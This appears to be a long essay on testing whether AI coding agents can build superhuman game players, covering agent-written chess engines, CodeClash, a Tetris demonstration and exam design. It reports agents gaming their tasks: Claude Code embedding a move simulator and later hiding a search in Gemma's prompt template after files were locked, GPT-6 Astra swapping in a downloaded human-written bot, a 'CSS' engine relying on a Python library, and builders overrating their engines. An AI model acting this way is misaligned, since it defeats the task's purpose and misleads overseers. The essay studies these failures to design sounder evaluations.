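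*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) examines 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote them between February and April 2026. Acher's usual opening prompt asked for an engine in a given language and mentioned Elo rating as a goal, but gave no advice on chess or design. He then installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for improvements. A typical engine written from scratch took 14 prompts. A check of 374 follow-up prompts found none that suggested a particular algorithm or feature. Acher therefore did not design the engines, but he kept the agents working and decided when to stop.

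| Engine | Prompts | Cost at uniform token prices | Builder's own rating | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, Claude Code | 3 | $2 | 2,212 | 2,096 |
| Rust, Claude Code (second attempt) | 55 | $103 | 1,879 | 1,989 |
| C++, Codex | 16 | $114 | 2,087 | 1,709 |
| Python, Codex | 10 | $40 | 1,800 | 1,616 |
| Assembly, Codex | 12 | $66 | 2,481 | 1,403 |
| COBOL, Codex | 24 | $474 | 1,600–1,700 | 1,365 |

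The strongest agent-written engines play at the level of good club players. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the top chess engines are above 3,500. Ratings from human and computer games are not strictly comparable, but if they were, the Java engine would score about one point in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak and about three points in 10,000 games against a top engine. Acher did not push for grandmaster strength and usually stopped once progress stalled, so these results don't show the most that the builders could have achieved.

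The builders used the standard design, in which the engine looks ahead and scores positions. One part of this design, quiescence search, stops the engine from scoring a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. For example, if the engine's queen takes a pawn on the last move it considers, the engine appears to have won a pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Quiescence search therefore keeps looking until the important captures are over.

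Acher and Jézéquel compared 26 versions of this routine and found the same five steps in each. Eleven also skipped hopeless captures, using a threshold of 900 to 950 hundredths of a pawn, about the value of a queen. The Chess Programming Wiki, a public reference site, recommends the same range. The code did not closely match any known engine, and Acher and Jézéquel found no earlier engine of similar scope in some of the languages, such as APL. The builders had evidently learned the design well enough to write it afresh in almost any language. That is impressive engineering, but they did not have to discover a method or train a network. A scan of the code and documentation found signs of a neural network in only one engine.

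### Why the builders overrated their engines

The builders usually began testing within the first two prompts, without being told how, but most badly misjudged their engines' strength. Acher and Jézéquel remeasured it in slower games against opponents of known strength. Of the 23 engines with both a claimed and a measured rating, 15 had claimed ratings at least 200 points too high, and only three had claimed ratings that were too low. The assembly engine was 1,078 points weaker than its builder's estimate, a gap at which the weaker player should score about one point in 500 games.

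The main cause was an inaccurate test opponent. Most builders tested their engines against Stockfish, using a setting that is supposed to lower its play to a chosen rating. On Acher's computer, Stockfish played at only about 2,050 when set to 2,400, and at about 2,150 when set to 2,600. A builder whose engine scored 50% against the 2,400 setting would therefore rate it about 350 points too high.

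The tests were also too fast and too short. Many allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds a move, which favours engines that don't look far ahead. A typical test had 10 to 30 games per opponent, and with 20 games between equal players, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 150 rating points. Small samples worsen the problem of lucky versions seen in Gauntlet, though they don't by themselves make ratings too high.

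As in Gauntlet, the builders seem to have mostly run the tests they described rather than invented their ratings, but they trusted the results too much. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, nine results were within 150 points of the builder's claim. However, for the seven engines that allowed a direct comparison, the repeated results averaged 348 points above the independent measurements.

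These mistakes affected the engines as well as the reports, because the builders used the same tests to decide which changes to keep. In one session, Codex estimated its C engine's rating at 1,670 to 1,972, but the measured rating was about 1,400. Work stopped after four prompts. Acher and Jézéquel later restarted Claude Code's C engine from its final version, with properly rated opponents and up to 30 more prompts. The engine's measured rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798 for about $30. They did not run a comparison with 30 more prompts and the old test, so the extra work may explain some of the gain. Claude Code judged that the engine had barely improved, because its 14-game matches were too short to show the difference.

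The second Rust session shows a related weakness in diagnosis. Claude Code replayed lost games, noticed that the engine often made early mistakes, and proposed a book of prepared opening moves. Acher and Jézéquel believe the fault lay in how the engine searched or scored positions, and that an opening book would only have hidden it. A builder that fixes only the visible problems may still produce a decent player, but it is less likely to make the kind of progress Straka made in Generals.io by looking for a common cause.

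### Engines that used a chess library

Two of the builders avoided part of the work by calling existing chess software. Acher asked Codex for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages. The early drafts used CSS only to display the board and relied on python-chess, a Python library, for the rules and legal moves. For a Rust engine, Codex wrote the search and scoring but used a library for the board and legal moves. Acher then had Claude Code write a Rust engine without a chess library, which became the second-strongest engine in the study.

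Acher and Jézéquel treat both cases as evasion. The CSS engine clearly defeated the purpose of the exercise, but the Rust case is more debatable, because a programmer would normally use such a library unless told not to. The agents did not always choose the easier option. While Claude Code was writing an engine in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands, Acher asked whether the chess logic should move into Python. Claude Code argued against the move and did the harder work of keeping the logic in Brainfuck.

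### Programs that compete while their builders revise them

Someone building a chess engine can work towards a fixed target, but in the CodeClash benchmark (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) the opponent changes after every round. Two language models each maintain a program that plays the same game. In the editing phase, each model has up to 30 turns to read files, run tests and change its program. The programs then play each other without help from the models, and both models receive the records of the games before the next round.

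The models retain only what they wrote in their files in earlier rounds, and they normally cannot see the rival's code. The six games are no-limit poker, RoboCode (a tank battle), BattleSnake (in which snakes try to survive on a grid), Core War, Halite and RobotRumble. Yang and colleagues tested eight models. Each of the 28 possible pairs played ten 15-round tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

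Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating at 1,389, followed by GPT-5 at 1,360 and OpenAI's o3 at 1,343. But Sonnet 4.5 came fourth in poker, where GPT-5 led it by 351 points. A test using a single game could therefore rank the models differently.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models adapted poorly. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the winner of a round is likely to have the better program, and both programs carry over into the next round. Even a model that adapted well would probably win less often after a loss.

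The records of how the models worked are better evidence. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge them, and on a sample of 100 records its judgements matched the majority view of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. In BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation for a loss in 46% of rounds. Models often explained a loss after reading only the first few lines of the game log, which did not reach the decisive moment.

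Almost 80% of o3's rounds contained edits with no basis in the game records or its own tests, yet it came third. Good first guesses may have been enough to beat other models, so an examiner could not tell from a relative ranking alone which builder worked most carefully.

Models also did badly against human programmers. Yang and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program by a human expert. They also had models climb ladders of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and no model reached the top of either. It's hard to tell how far the models got. Yang and colleagues call GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 in RobotRumble the best result, which would mean it beat nearly every human program, but they also describe the results as broadly consistent with the main ranking, where GPT-5 mini came fifth.

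*CodeClash* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but all these results are for models from 2025, so they don't establish the current limit. No results for newer models seem to have come out. LLM Skirmish, a newer contest, uses a similar cycle of five rounds in a strategy game. In StarSkirmish Bench, the StarCraft contest described earlier, even the much newer GPT-6 Astra did badly against the best human-written programs, though under a tight time limit.

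Planet Wars is a strategy game with regular programming contests. A program designed with a language model came third in a contest in September 2025. The winner of a 2026 contest combined hand-written rules with a simulator that predicted the consequences of each action. In *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026*, Simon Lucas of Queen Mary University of London writes that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning have produced the best results so far. He also asks for more entries from systems that use language models to write code, so their record may partly reflect how few have taken part.

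### The Tetris demonstration

In June 2026, the GPU rental company Lambda had Claude Code spend two and a half days at the computer-vision conference CVPR trying to make Google's Gemma 4 model better at a Tetris-like game. Gemma's weights never changed, though Lambda's *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker* describes the work as teaching. Claude Code chose which version of Gemma to use, how to show it the board, what instructions to give it and how to run it, and Gemma chose the moves.

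Each experiment was a game of up to 30 minutes. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 468 experiments across 90 ideas. It used Lambda's software to record the settings and score of each experiment and look up which had done best. Gemma began by pressing "down" repeatedly and scored 0, but its best score by the end was 16.

*Claude Spent $1200 Teaching Gemma to Play Tetris*, an account of a later talk by Lambda's chief scientist, Chuan Li, reports that Gemma survived for the full 30 minutes and cleared 12 lines. An average human could easily do much better, so the result is far from superhuman.

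The largest improvement came from moving one instruction. Claude Code had collected its advice in a prompt of about 7,000 characters, and the instruction to stop overthinking and place the piece appeared near the beginning of that prompt. Moving the instruction next to the description of the board raised the score from 9 to 16. It took about 100 games to find the right instruction and position. This was real experimental work, but it didn't involve choosing a network, reward or learning algorithm.

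The scores were also noisy. The same settings scored 7 in one game and 3 in another, so Claude Code tested each idea several times and compared the medians. Lambda writes that Claude Code learned to do this, but according to the account of Li's talk, Lambda required it. This matters for judging Claude Code because knowing when to distrust a result is an important research skill. The published score of 16 is a peak, so the final settings may typically score less.

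Lambda spent about $1,200 on Claude, or roughly $2.70 per experiment. It counts the computing as free because the 16 H100 GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Renting all of them for the whole period at $2.60 an hour, the price in Ataraxos's cost estimate, would have cost about $2,500. Early experiments cost up to $30 each in Claude usage. Lambda's staff asked Claude Code why, and it found that part of the record-keeping software was sending it large amounts of useless data.

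### How much the humans helped

Lambda reports "no human intervention", but its staff had to stop Claude Code from bypassing Gemma. According to the account of Li's talk, an early score of 15 million came from a simulator that Claude Code had written into the game's code to calculate the best moves. After Lambda locked the game files, Claude Code hid a search for good moves in the template that produced Gemma's prompts, so Gemma only had to copy the answers. Lambda then restricted the template too. Later, when progress stalled, project lead David Hartmann answered a question from Claude Code, and the score rose from 7 to 9.

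Claude Code therefore chose the experiments largely by itself, but it had some help. Whether its shortcuts count as cheating depends on the task. Lambda wanted to improve Gemma's play, so a program that calculated the moves was cheating. If the task had been to build the strongest possible Tetris player, writing that program would have been the sensible solution, as long as it didn't change the rules or scoring.

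A Connect Four trial comes closer to testing whether a builder can train a player. Joshua Sherwood, Ben Aybar and Benjamin Kaplan asked coding agents to build a complete AlphaZero system for the game from a brief description, without giving them papers or code. Astrobobo (2026), a site that summarises research, reports that the strongest agents can now do this. The builder must connect a simulator, a network, search and self-play, which neither the chess engines nor the Tetris demonstration required. But Connect Four is a small game, and its outcome under perfect play has been known since 1988. As with Go, applying AlphaZero's published method is also weak evidence that a builder could invent a method of its own.

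## Choosing the game and grading the player

In all these trials, the AI agents built players for games that programs had already mastered, or their players faced only other programs. No agent had to build a player that beats the best humans at a game programs had not yet mastered. That task requires a suitable game, and hobbyists and small teams are quickly writing superhuman programs for those that remain.

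### A shrinking list of games

The game needs strong human players, since otherwise beating them proves little. It needs an interface that its owner permits and that runs fast enough for practice. Ideally, nobody has published a strong program for it or instructions for building one.

Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game, would have looked like a good candidate when it came out in March 2026. The player fights through three acts of turn-based battles, adding cards to a deck along the way, and losing one fight ends the run. By November, *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had described players that win 68% to 80% of runs at the highest standard difficulty, depending on the character. The best earlier players that didn't use search averaged about 8%, on an older version of the game. AlphaDefect learned with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and mostly used one consumer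 GPU at a time.

AlphaDefect is not clearly superhuman. People who upload their runs win only 11% to 20% of them at this difficulty, but they include players of all skill levels. Of the 124 people who had uploaded at least 20 runs with a character called the Defect, three had won at least 80%, which is about AlphaDefect's rate. Those three may be as good as AlphaDefect, or they may have been lucky. Someone who wins 65% of runs in the long term has about a 12% chance of winning 16 or more out of 20. An examiner could get a better answer by giving AlphaDefect and a group of experts the same seeds. But the game has lost much of its value as a test, because the paper explains how to train such a player.

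Programs are also becoming strong at the original Slay the Spire. *Amber Eye*, by the hobbyist 8e9f, describes an AlphaZero-style program that won 90 of 100 games with one character after about a month of training on a desktop computer. 8e9f calls this "approaching top-level play", so the best humans may still be ahead. Language models that play the game directly do much worse. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, a report for Epoch AI by a different Chen (2026), puts their best win rate at the hardest setting at 20%. A language model that took the test would therefore have to build a player much stronger than itself.

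In October 2026 a Reddit user called ToraxXx shared a player for the real-time strategy game Warcraft III. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that it wins 90% of its games against the "insane" built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. Training adjusted that income to keep the player's win rate near 50%, so the opponent was never too easy or too hard. There seem to be no published results against strong humans. ToraxXx said that such a project was a "big time investment" until recently, and suggested that coding agents could help make the game run faster. If so, unsolved games will run out even faster.

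Several well-known games still appear to have no program that reliably beats the best humans at the full game.

| Game | Notable result | What is missing | Drawback as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions with 17 heroes | A win with all the heroes | The game runs slowly, and every exam game needs five professionals |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players | A long series against top professionals under agreed limits | DeepMind has published its method |
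| Warcraft III | 90% against the "insane" opponent | Any result against strong humans | Speed limits would cause the same arguments as in StarCraft II |
| Freeciv | Fable 5's players won some games against a novice-level opponent | Any result against strong humans | Games last hundreds of turns |
| Slay the Spire 2 | AlphaDefect wins 68% to 80% of runs | A comparison with the best humans on the same seeds | The recipe is public |

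Freeciv looks like the best compromise. It is open source, so nobody has to ask a publisher for permission, and players take turns, so reaction speed matters little. Small maps would shorten the games. But Freeciv has fewer strong human players than StarCraft II, and an examiner would have to check that they are good enough to make a win meaningful. Whichever game is chosen, the examiner should check it again just before each test.

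### Inventing a game instead

An invented game, like Gauntlet's roguelike, rules out memorised strategies. But nobody is an expert at a new game, so a player could beat everyone who has tried it and still be weak. A win rate means little unless we know how strong the opponents were. For example, *This Cyberpunk TCG AI has a 97% win rate* (Self, 2026) describes an AI opponent in a fan-made simulator for a trading card game. A superhuman program could win 97% of its games, but so could a competent one that mostly played beginners.

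An examiner could pay people to learn the game for a few months. They would still lack the knowledge that a community builds up over years, so the human standard would be lower than in an established game.

Changing the rules of an established game keeps its human experts relevant, but a small change does little to stop existing solutions from carrying over. Slay the Spire 2 gained a sixth character, the Fool, in a November update. Chen and colleagues trained a new network for the Fool with much the same method, and after 3.5 days it won 62% of runs without search. They also moved their Defect network to the updated game, giving it only the new version's data on cards and other content. It won 77% of runs with no further training.

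A better change would make the known method fail while leaving human experience useful. Hiding part of the board, as in Fog of War chess, does this because AlphaZero's ordinary tree search no longer works.

### What the builder receives

The examiner should supply the real game but not a fast simulator. The decision to write one was among the most valuable in the Generals.io project, and a builder that is given a simulator cannot show the same judgement. The builder does need a way to check the simulator it writes, so the examiner could also supply recorded games between weak programs, which show the rules without revealing good strategy.

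The original software may be fast enough anyway. AlphaDefect practised in a few hundred copies of the actual game with the graphics removed, making 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second in total. At that speed, the 1.3 billion decisions used to train one of its networks take one and a half to three days.

AlphaStar depended on human games to discover long plans, but none of the networks tested in AlphaDefect were trained on human games. An examiner who wants to know whether the builder can find an alternative to learning from human games should withhold expert games.

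Human researchers read the literature, so a builder without access to papers would be working under unusual conditions, but one with access to the open web might find a finished program. A fixed offline library of general machine-learning papers, with none about the chosen game, would give every builder the same papers, though it would not remove what the model already remembers.

A time limit alone does not make budgets equal. McPheeters gives every model in StarSkirmish Bench one hour, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which came second, cost just over a tenth as much per run as GPT-6 Astra. The examiner should therefore also cap GPU-hours, the CPUs that run the game, and spending on the model.

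The compute cap has to leave room for failed experiments. AlphaDefect's first network, for the Defect, took 6.7 billion decisions to train because the team was still developing the method. The other five networks took 1.3 to 2.1 billion each. In Generals.io, the listed experiments used 5.3 times as much compute as the final run. Both projects' totals leave out some abandoned work, so five times the compute expected for the final run is a sensible minimum. For a game like Generals.io, 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough, which is eight GPUs for 26 days, or about $13,000 at the $2.60 an hour used earlier.

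The examiner also has to decide whether the player must learn. The Gauntlet builders whose programs Huang and Xiao describe wrote rules by hand. A requirement to train a network would be easy to evade, because a builder could add a small network that hardly affects the player's choices. A better approach is to pick a game in which hand-written programs have stayed below the top humans despite years of work. If a builder then succeeded with rules alone, the result would be remarkable, but it would reveal little about machine-learning research, so the examiner should report it separately.

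### Copied programs and leaked information

Builders sometimes try to use other people's programs. In a public StarSkirmish match on October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra struggled against Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written program. It then downloaded Stardust, the top-rated human-written program, and tried to use it in place of its own. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, PC Gamer, 2026) also covers the incident. The models had no internet access in the benchmark round that McPheeters published two weeks later.

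Blocking the internet prevents downloads, and comparing the finished code with known programs catches some copying from memory. Neither catches a known design rewritten in new code. For a trained player, the examiner can rerun the builder's training program from random weights. If this produces a player of similar strength, the builder has delivered a working method and not just a network from somewhere else. The check takes as much compute as one more final training run.

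The player also must not see hidden parts of the game. AlphaDefect's search was supposed to guess the order of the cards still to come, but Chen and colleagues found that some hidden information had leaked into it. Fixing the leak lowered the Fool's win rate only from 68.4% to 68.0% on the same 3,000 seeds.

A bigger leak could greatly increase the player's win rate. Chen and colleagues took 241 runs that the Defect network had lost in the last two fights, went back to just before those fights and drew new random outcomes. A separate program that knew the outcomes in advance won both fights in 79% of cases, compared with 41% for the network, which did not know them. Some of the gap comes from the program's more thorough search. To prevent such leaks, the examiner should run the game on a separate machine that sends the player only what a human would see.

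Test seeds should stay secret, as in Gauntlet, and the safest way to ensure this is to draw them after the builder has delivered the player. Chen and colleagues had used some of their test seeds to choose between networks and settings. On 1,000 new seeds, the Fool's gain from search was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 on the original seeds. Chance could explain the difference, but using test seeds to make such choices tends to inflate the results on those seeds.

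An error in packaging the player can also ruin an exam. When Chen and colleagues first packaged one network for the released game, an error erased what it had learned about individual cards, and it won 11 of 28 runs. The corrected version won 117 of 151. A short public trial of the delivered player before the real exam would catch most such errors.

### Limits for a match against humans

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a match between a human and a program can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they see, how they act, how much they have practised, what reference material they have, how much computing power they have, how emotions affect them, and how much common sense they have. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a program that is essentially a human being.

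They also observe that human contests usually have explicit rules about what competitors can perceive and do, while differences in knowledge, calculation and nerve count as part of skill. An examiner could likewise give a program the same view of the game as a human and similar limits on its actions, but let it keep the benefit of its practice and calculation.

A fair match between a program and a human is simple to arrange in a board game, since someone can type in the position and make the program's move. A real-time game needs a limit on the program's actions in any short period, because AlphaStar's average speed concealed bursts of inhuman speed. Delaying the program's reactions is not enough either. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that OpenAI Five reacted at roughly human speed but still interrupted spells and coordinated abilities in ways that seemed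 impossible for people. Turn-based games avoid most of these problems, as do games like Generals.io that give everyone the same move limit.

The examiner should also fix the player's hardware and thinking time. Amber Eye examined about 262,000 positions for each move and took 30 to 60 minutes a game. That might be acceptable in a single-player game but would be too slow for many human opponents.

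The examiner should also publish a sample of the player's games before the match so that opponents can study them, since human professionals normally prepare for each other. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov complained that he had not seen its earlier games.

### Levels and their costs

A scale with several levels would give credit for a strong player that falls short of the best humans, as AlphaStar did.

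| Level | Opponents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Simple scripted programs |
| 2 | The game's hardest built-in opponents, or programs of middling strength |
| 3 | The best existing program |
| 4 | Strong amateurs |
| 5 | The best human players |
| 6 | People and programs that have time to search for the player's weaknesses |

To pass a level, the player should score above 50% by a margin that luck is unlikely to explain. Only a player that passes level 5 is superhuman.

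The lower levels could use graded opponents, as StarSkirmish Bench does. McPheeters first gave the builders' programs Elo ratings based on games between all the entrants, then replaced these with win rates against 13 fixed opponents. A new model's score no longer depends on which other models enter, so scores from different years are easier to compare. The same people will not always be available to play, so the human levels need ratings from an established ladder instead of fixed opponents.

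The examiner should record the resources used to reach each level as well as the final level. The builder could save a copy of its player every day, along with the total GPU-hours, processor time and model costs so far. After the deadline, the examiner would test these copies to find the earliest one that passes each level. The examiner should then require that copy to pass again in new games, to guard against a lucky pass.

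AlphaDefect shows why the amount of training matters. The Defect network reached a 60% win rate in tests during training after about 3.8 billion decisions. The network for the Ironclad, a character the team trained later with an improved method, needed about 0.75 billion. The comparison is rough because the characters and game versions differ, but a final win rate alone would not show this progress.

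### How many games the exam needs

If a player scores a fraction *s* of the available points, its lead in Elo points is

400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

Ataraxos scored 17 points in 20 games against Niemeijer, or 85%. The logarithm of 0.85/0.15 is 0.753, which gives the rating lead of about 300 points mentioned earlier.

A short match leaves a lot of uncertainty around such a figure. If a player wins a fraction *p* of *n* games without draws, an approximate 95% range for its true win rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

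(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Generals.io player beat shimatetsu 32 games to 18, so p is 0.64 and n is 50. The formula gives a win rate of 0.630 ± 0.129, or roughly 50% to 76%. The Generals.io player was probably stronger, but the result is consistent with almost no advantage. A more cautious, exact calculation puts the lower end just under 50%.

| Match | Score | 95% range for the true score | Lead in Elo points |
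|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer: 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 85% | 73% to 97% | About 300 (170 to 620) |
| Generals.io player against shimatetsu: 32–18 | 64% | 50% to 76% | About 100 (0 to 200) |
| Generals.io player against Mithraaaa: 189–67 | 74% | 68% to 79% | About 180 (130 to 230) |
| A Fable 5 player against StarCraft II's Harder opponent: 16–0 | 100% | 79% to 100% | At least 230 |

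The Wilson formula does not allow for draws, so the first range comes from the spread of the individual results. The lower limit of the last range comes from a true win rate of 79.4%. A player with that rate would win 16 games in a row with a probability of 0.794¹⁶, or 0.025, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% range. The lead has no upper limit, because a perfect score doesn't show how much stronger the player is.

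The closer the player is in strength to its opponents, the more games an exam needs. A player that wins 75% of its games needs about 30 games for an 80% chance of showing that it is stronger than its opponents. One that wins 60% needs about 190, and one that wins 55% needs about 780.

Games against top humans are expensive. Niemeijer's fees for 20 games came to $1,300, or $65 a game. At that rate, 190 games would cost about $12,000 and 780 would cost about $51,000, both more than the final training run of Ataraxos cost. A public ladder is far cheaper, as the Generals.io project found, but the examiner has less control over who plays and how seriously they play.

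All these ranges assume that the games are independent, which is false if a human discovers a weakness partway through a match and keeps using it. The examiner should therefore compare the early games with the late ones, since a fall in the program's win rate would be a warning even if the overall score looked good.

Grading the builder's reliability also takes several sessions, as in Gauntlet. StarSkirmish Bench runs each model five times, and each resulting program plays 234 exam games. The gap between a model's best and worst programs was 18 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon, nine for GPT-6 Astra and eight for Claude Opus 5.5. Luck in the exam alone could produce an average gap of up to about eight points among five equally good programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore have been quite consistent, but Gemini 4 Argon's programs almost certainly differed in strength.

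### Players who hunt for weaknesses

Even thousands of games can miss a weakness if the opponents never look for it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was already far stronger than any human. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned. The attacker looked ahead much as AlphaZero does, but used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

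The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. In the most effective attack, it led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer save it. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

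KataGo had a superhuman rating but was highly exploitable. In its practice games, it had learned to beat opponents that played like itself, and those opponents seldom built such rings.

A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, over many rounds. The third used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trick without learning to counter it in general.

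Level 6 can therefore measure how hard a player's weaknesses are to find, but it cannot prove that there are none. The examiner could train attackers with 1%, 10% and then 100% of the player's training compute, and record the smallest amount that produces a winning strategy. People should also get unlimited games against the player for a month, with a prize for anyone who wins consistently. An overall win rate would not be enough. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, yet Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row.

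A player that earned level 5 in a properly arranged match should keep that grade if it fails level 6, because specialists have not yet built a player that passes level 6, even in Go. No published method reliably produces a player that can hold out against well-funded attackers, so building one would be unusually good evidence of research ability.

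## How well the task stands in for AI research

A player's strength matters here only if it is evidence about the builder's research ability. Players built by human teams are a good starting point because their records show what the work required. The compute figures below cover different hardware and omit different parts of the work, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Player | Authors | Elapsed time | Final-run compute | Research compute | Human games | Method | Level reached |
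|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 20 | Unpublished | About 4 GPU-years, without the practice games | Unpublished | 28 million positions | New | Beat the European champion |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 | Unpublished | 64 GPUs for training; machines playing the games unpublished | Unpublished | None | New | Superhuman |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 13 | Unpublished | 19 or 178 TPU-years, depending on the run | Unpublished | None | Simplified from AlphaGo Zero | Superhuman |
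| KataGo | 1 | Unpublished | 1.4 GPU-years | Unpublished | None | Improved from AlphaZero | Superhuman |
| OpenAI Five | 25 | At least 2 years | 770 petaflop/s-days | More than 920 petaflop/s-days, with Rerun | None | Existing, at a new scale | Superhuman with 17 heroes |
| AlphaStar | 42 | Almost 3 years | 46 TPU-years | Unpublished | 971,000 games | New | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Libratus | 2 | About a year of intensive work | 12 million core-hours, including play | 25 million core-hours | None before the match | New search | Superhuman |
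| Pluribus | 2 | Unpublished | 12,400 core-hours | Unpublished | None | New search | Probably superhuman |
| DeepNash | 34 | Unpublished | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | Unpublished | None | New | Expert, below the best humans |
| Ataraxos | 6 | Unpublished | 3,072 GPU-hours | Unpublished | None | New combination of the team's earlier methods | Superhuman |
| Generals.io, first player | 2 | Unpublished | About 40 GPU-hours | Unpublished | 16,320 games | Borrowed | Top 25 humans |
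| Generals.io, second player | 3 | About 9 months | 672 GPU-hours | More than 3,550 GPU-hours | None | Mostly borrowed | Superhuman |

Author counts are a poor measure of labour, because they don't show how long anyone worked. Only five of AlphaZero's 13 authors did the core work. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) names three joint leaders among DeepNash's 34 authors and lists the Stratego champion Vincent de Boer as an outside consultant. Other author lists leave out people who helped. Berner and colleagues thank 18 playtesters and a dozen support staff at Google and Microsoft, none of them among OpenAI Five's 25 authors. Pluribus has two authors, but most of its code came from earlier work in Sandholm's laboratory. A builder that matched DeepNash would therefore not have done the work of 34 people.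 Hours worked would be a much better measure, but none of these teams published them.

### What AI agents have managed so far

No AI agent appears to have attempted the full task, but agents are improving quickly at parts of it. The Gauntlet results described earlier ran to July 2026, and Huang and Xiao have since tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's players never won a game against StarCraft II's hardest built-in opponent and won about 5% of their Civilization games against a normal-strength one. Astra's players did far better against both.

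| Trial | Builder | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II (Gauntlet) | GPT-6 Astra | 16, 5 and 12 wins in 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent |
| Civilization (Gauntlet) | GPT-6 Astra | All 48 games against a normal-strength built-in opponent |
| StarCraft: Brood War (StarSkirmish Bench) | GPT-6 Astra | 7% of games against the three best human-written programs |
| Chess engines | Claude Code | About 2,100 Elo, the level of a good club player |
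| CodeClash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No rounds won against a human expert's program |
| Tetris | Claude Code | Gemma survived for 30 minutes, still well below an average human |
| Connect Four | Several coding agents | A trained player about as strong as an existing solver |

Astra's StarCraft II players did best against the opponents they had practised on. The ones it built to beat the Elite opponent won at most one game in six against the hardest level. This is a problem for building a superhuman player, because there is no superhuman opponent to practise against. The human teams solved it with self-play, which lets a player become stronger than every opponent it starts with. Among the agents' trials, only Connect Four required self-play.

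### What the task measures well

The task covers a whole project, including problems that nobody points out to the builder. For example, Straka and colleagues built a second Generals.io player that beat Straka's first in 22 of 23 games, losing only to a connection failure. Much of the improvement came from tracing several problems to a slow simulator. A test that asked for a faster simulator would have told the builder the cause. The second player also trained for about 17 times as many GPU-hours, so the diagnosis doesn't explain all of the improvement.

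There is also good evidence that experiments affect the score. When Huang and Xiao had models write a player for their unpublished roguelike in one attempt, without running the game, even the best model averaged no more than 27%. Letting the models run the game raised scores by 10 to 78 percentage points. Recalling good strategies from training is therefore not enough for a high score, at least in an unfamiliar game.

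A second experiment tested whether better evidence leads to a better player. Huang and Xiao paused Fable 5 partway through its sessions and continued each session in two copies. One copy kept checking its player on the same practice seeds, and the other received new seeds. Nine of the twelve pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new seeds produced the stronger player, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. If the seeds had made no difference, a nine-for-nine result would happen about once in 512 tries. The experiment found no clear effect for two other models. Opus 5 was already close to a perfect score, and some copies of Sonnet 5 never used the seeds. So sound testing can raise the score, though the evidence comes from one model and one game.

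The score is objective, but it measures the player rather than the research. In one Civilization session, the builder noticed that new settlers kept disappearing. It blamed enemy attacks and twice built escorts, which didn't solve the problem. It then found a line in the game's log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, changed its building rule, and confirmed the fix by replaying the same game. The investigation was sound, yet the finished player won only two of 16 exam games. In another session, GPT-5.6-sol worked for about 190 hours and tried some 300 versions of a player that won no games, while two other sessions with the same model and settings produced players that won 12 and 16 games.

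A fixed budget forces builders to ration computing time, which Gauntlet's builders never had to do. Most of the human teams had enough computing time for only one or two full-length training runs, so they had to decide which smaller experiments to trust. Companies training large language models face the same decision.

### Two benchmarks closer to AI research

Researchers have also built tests from the ordinary work of AI laboratories. RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) compared language-model agents with human experts on AI research and development. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out that end-to-end tests of this kind mix the ability to write working code with the ability to choose good experiments. They designed *TasteVal* to measure only the ability to choose and interpret experiments.

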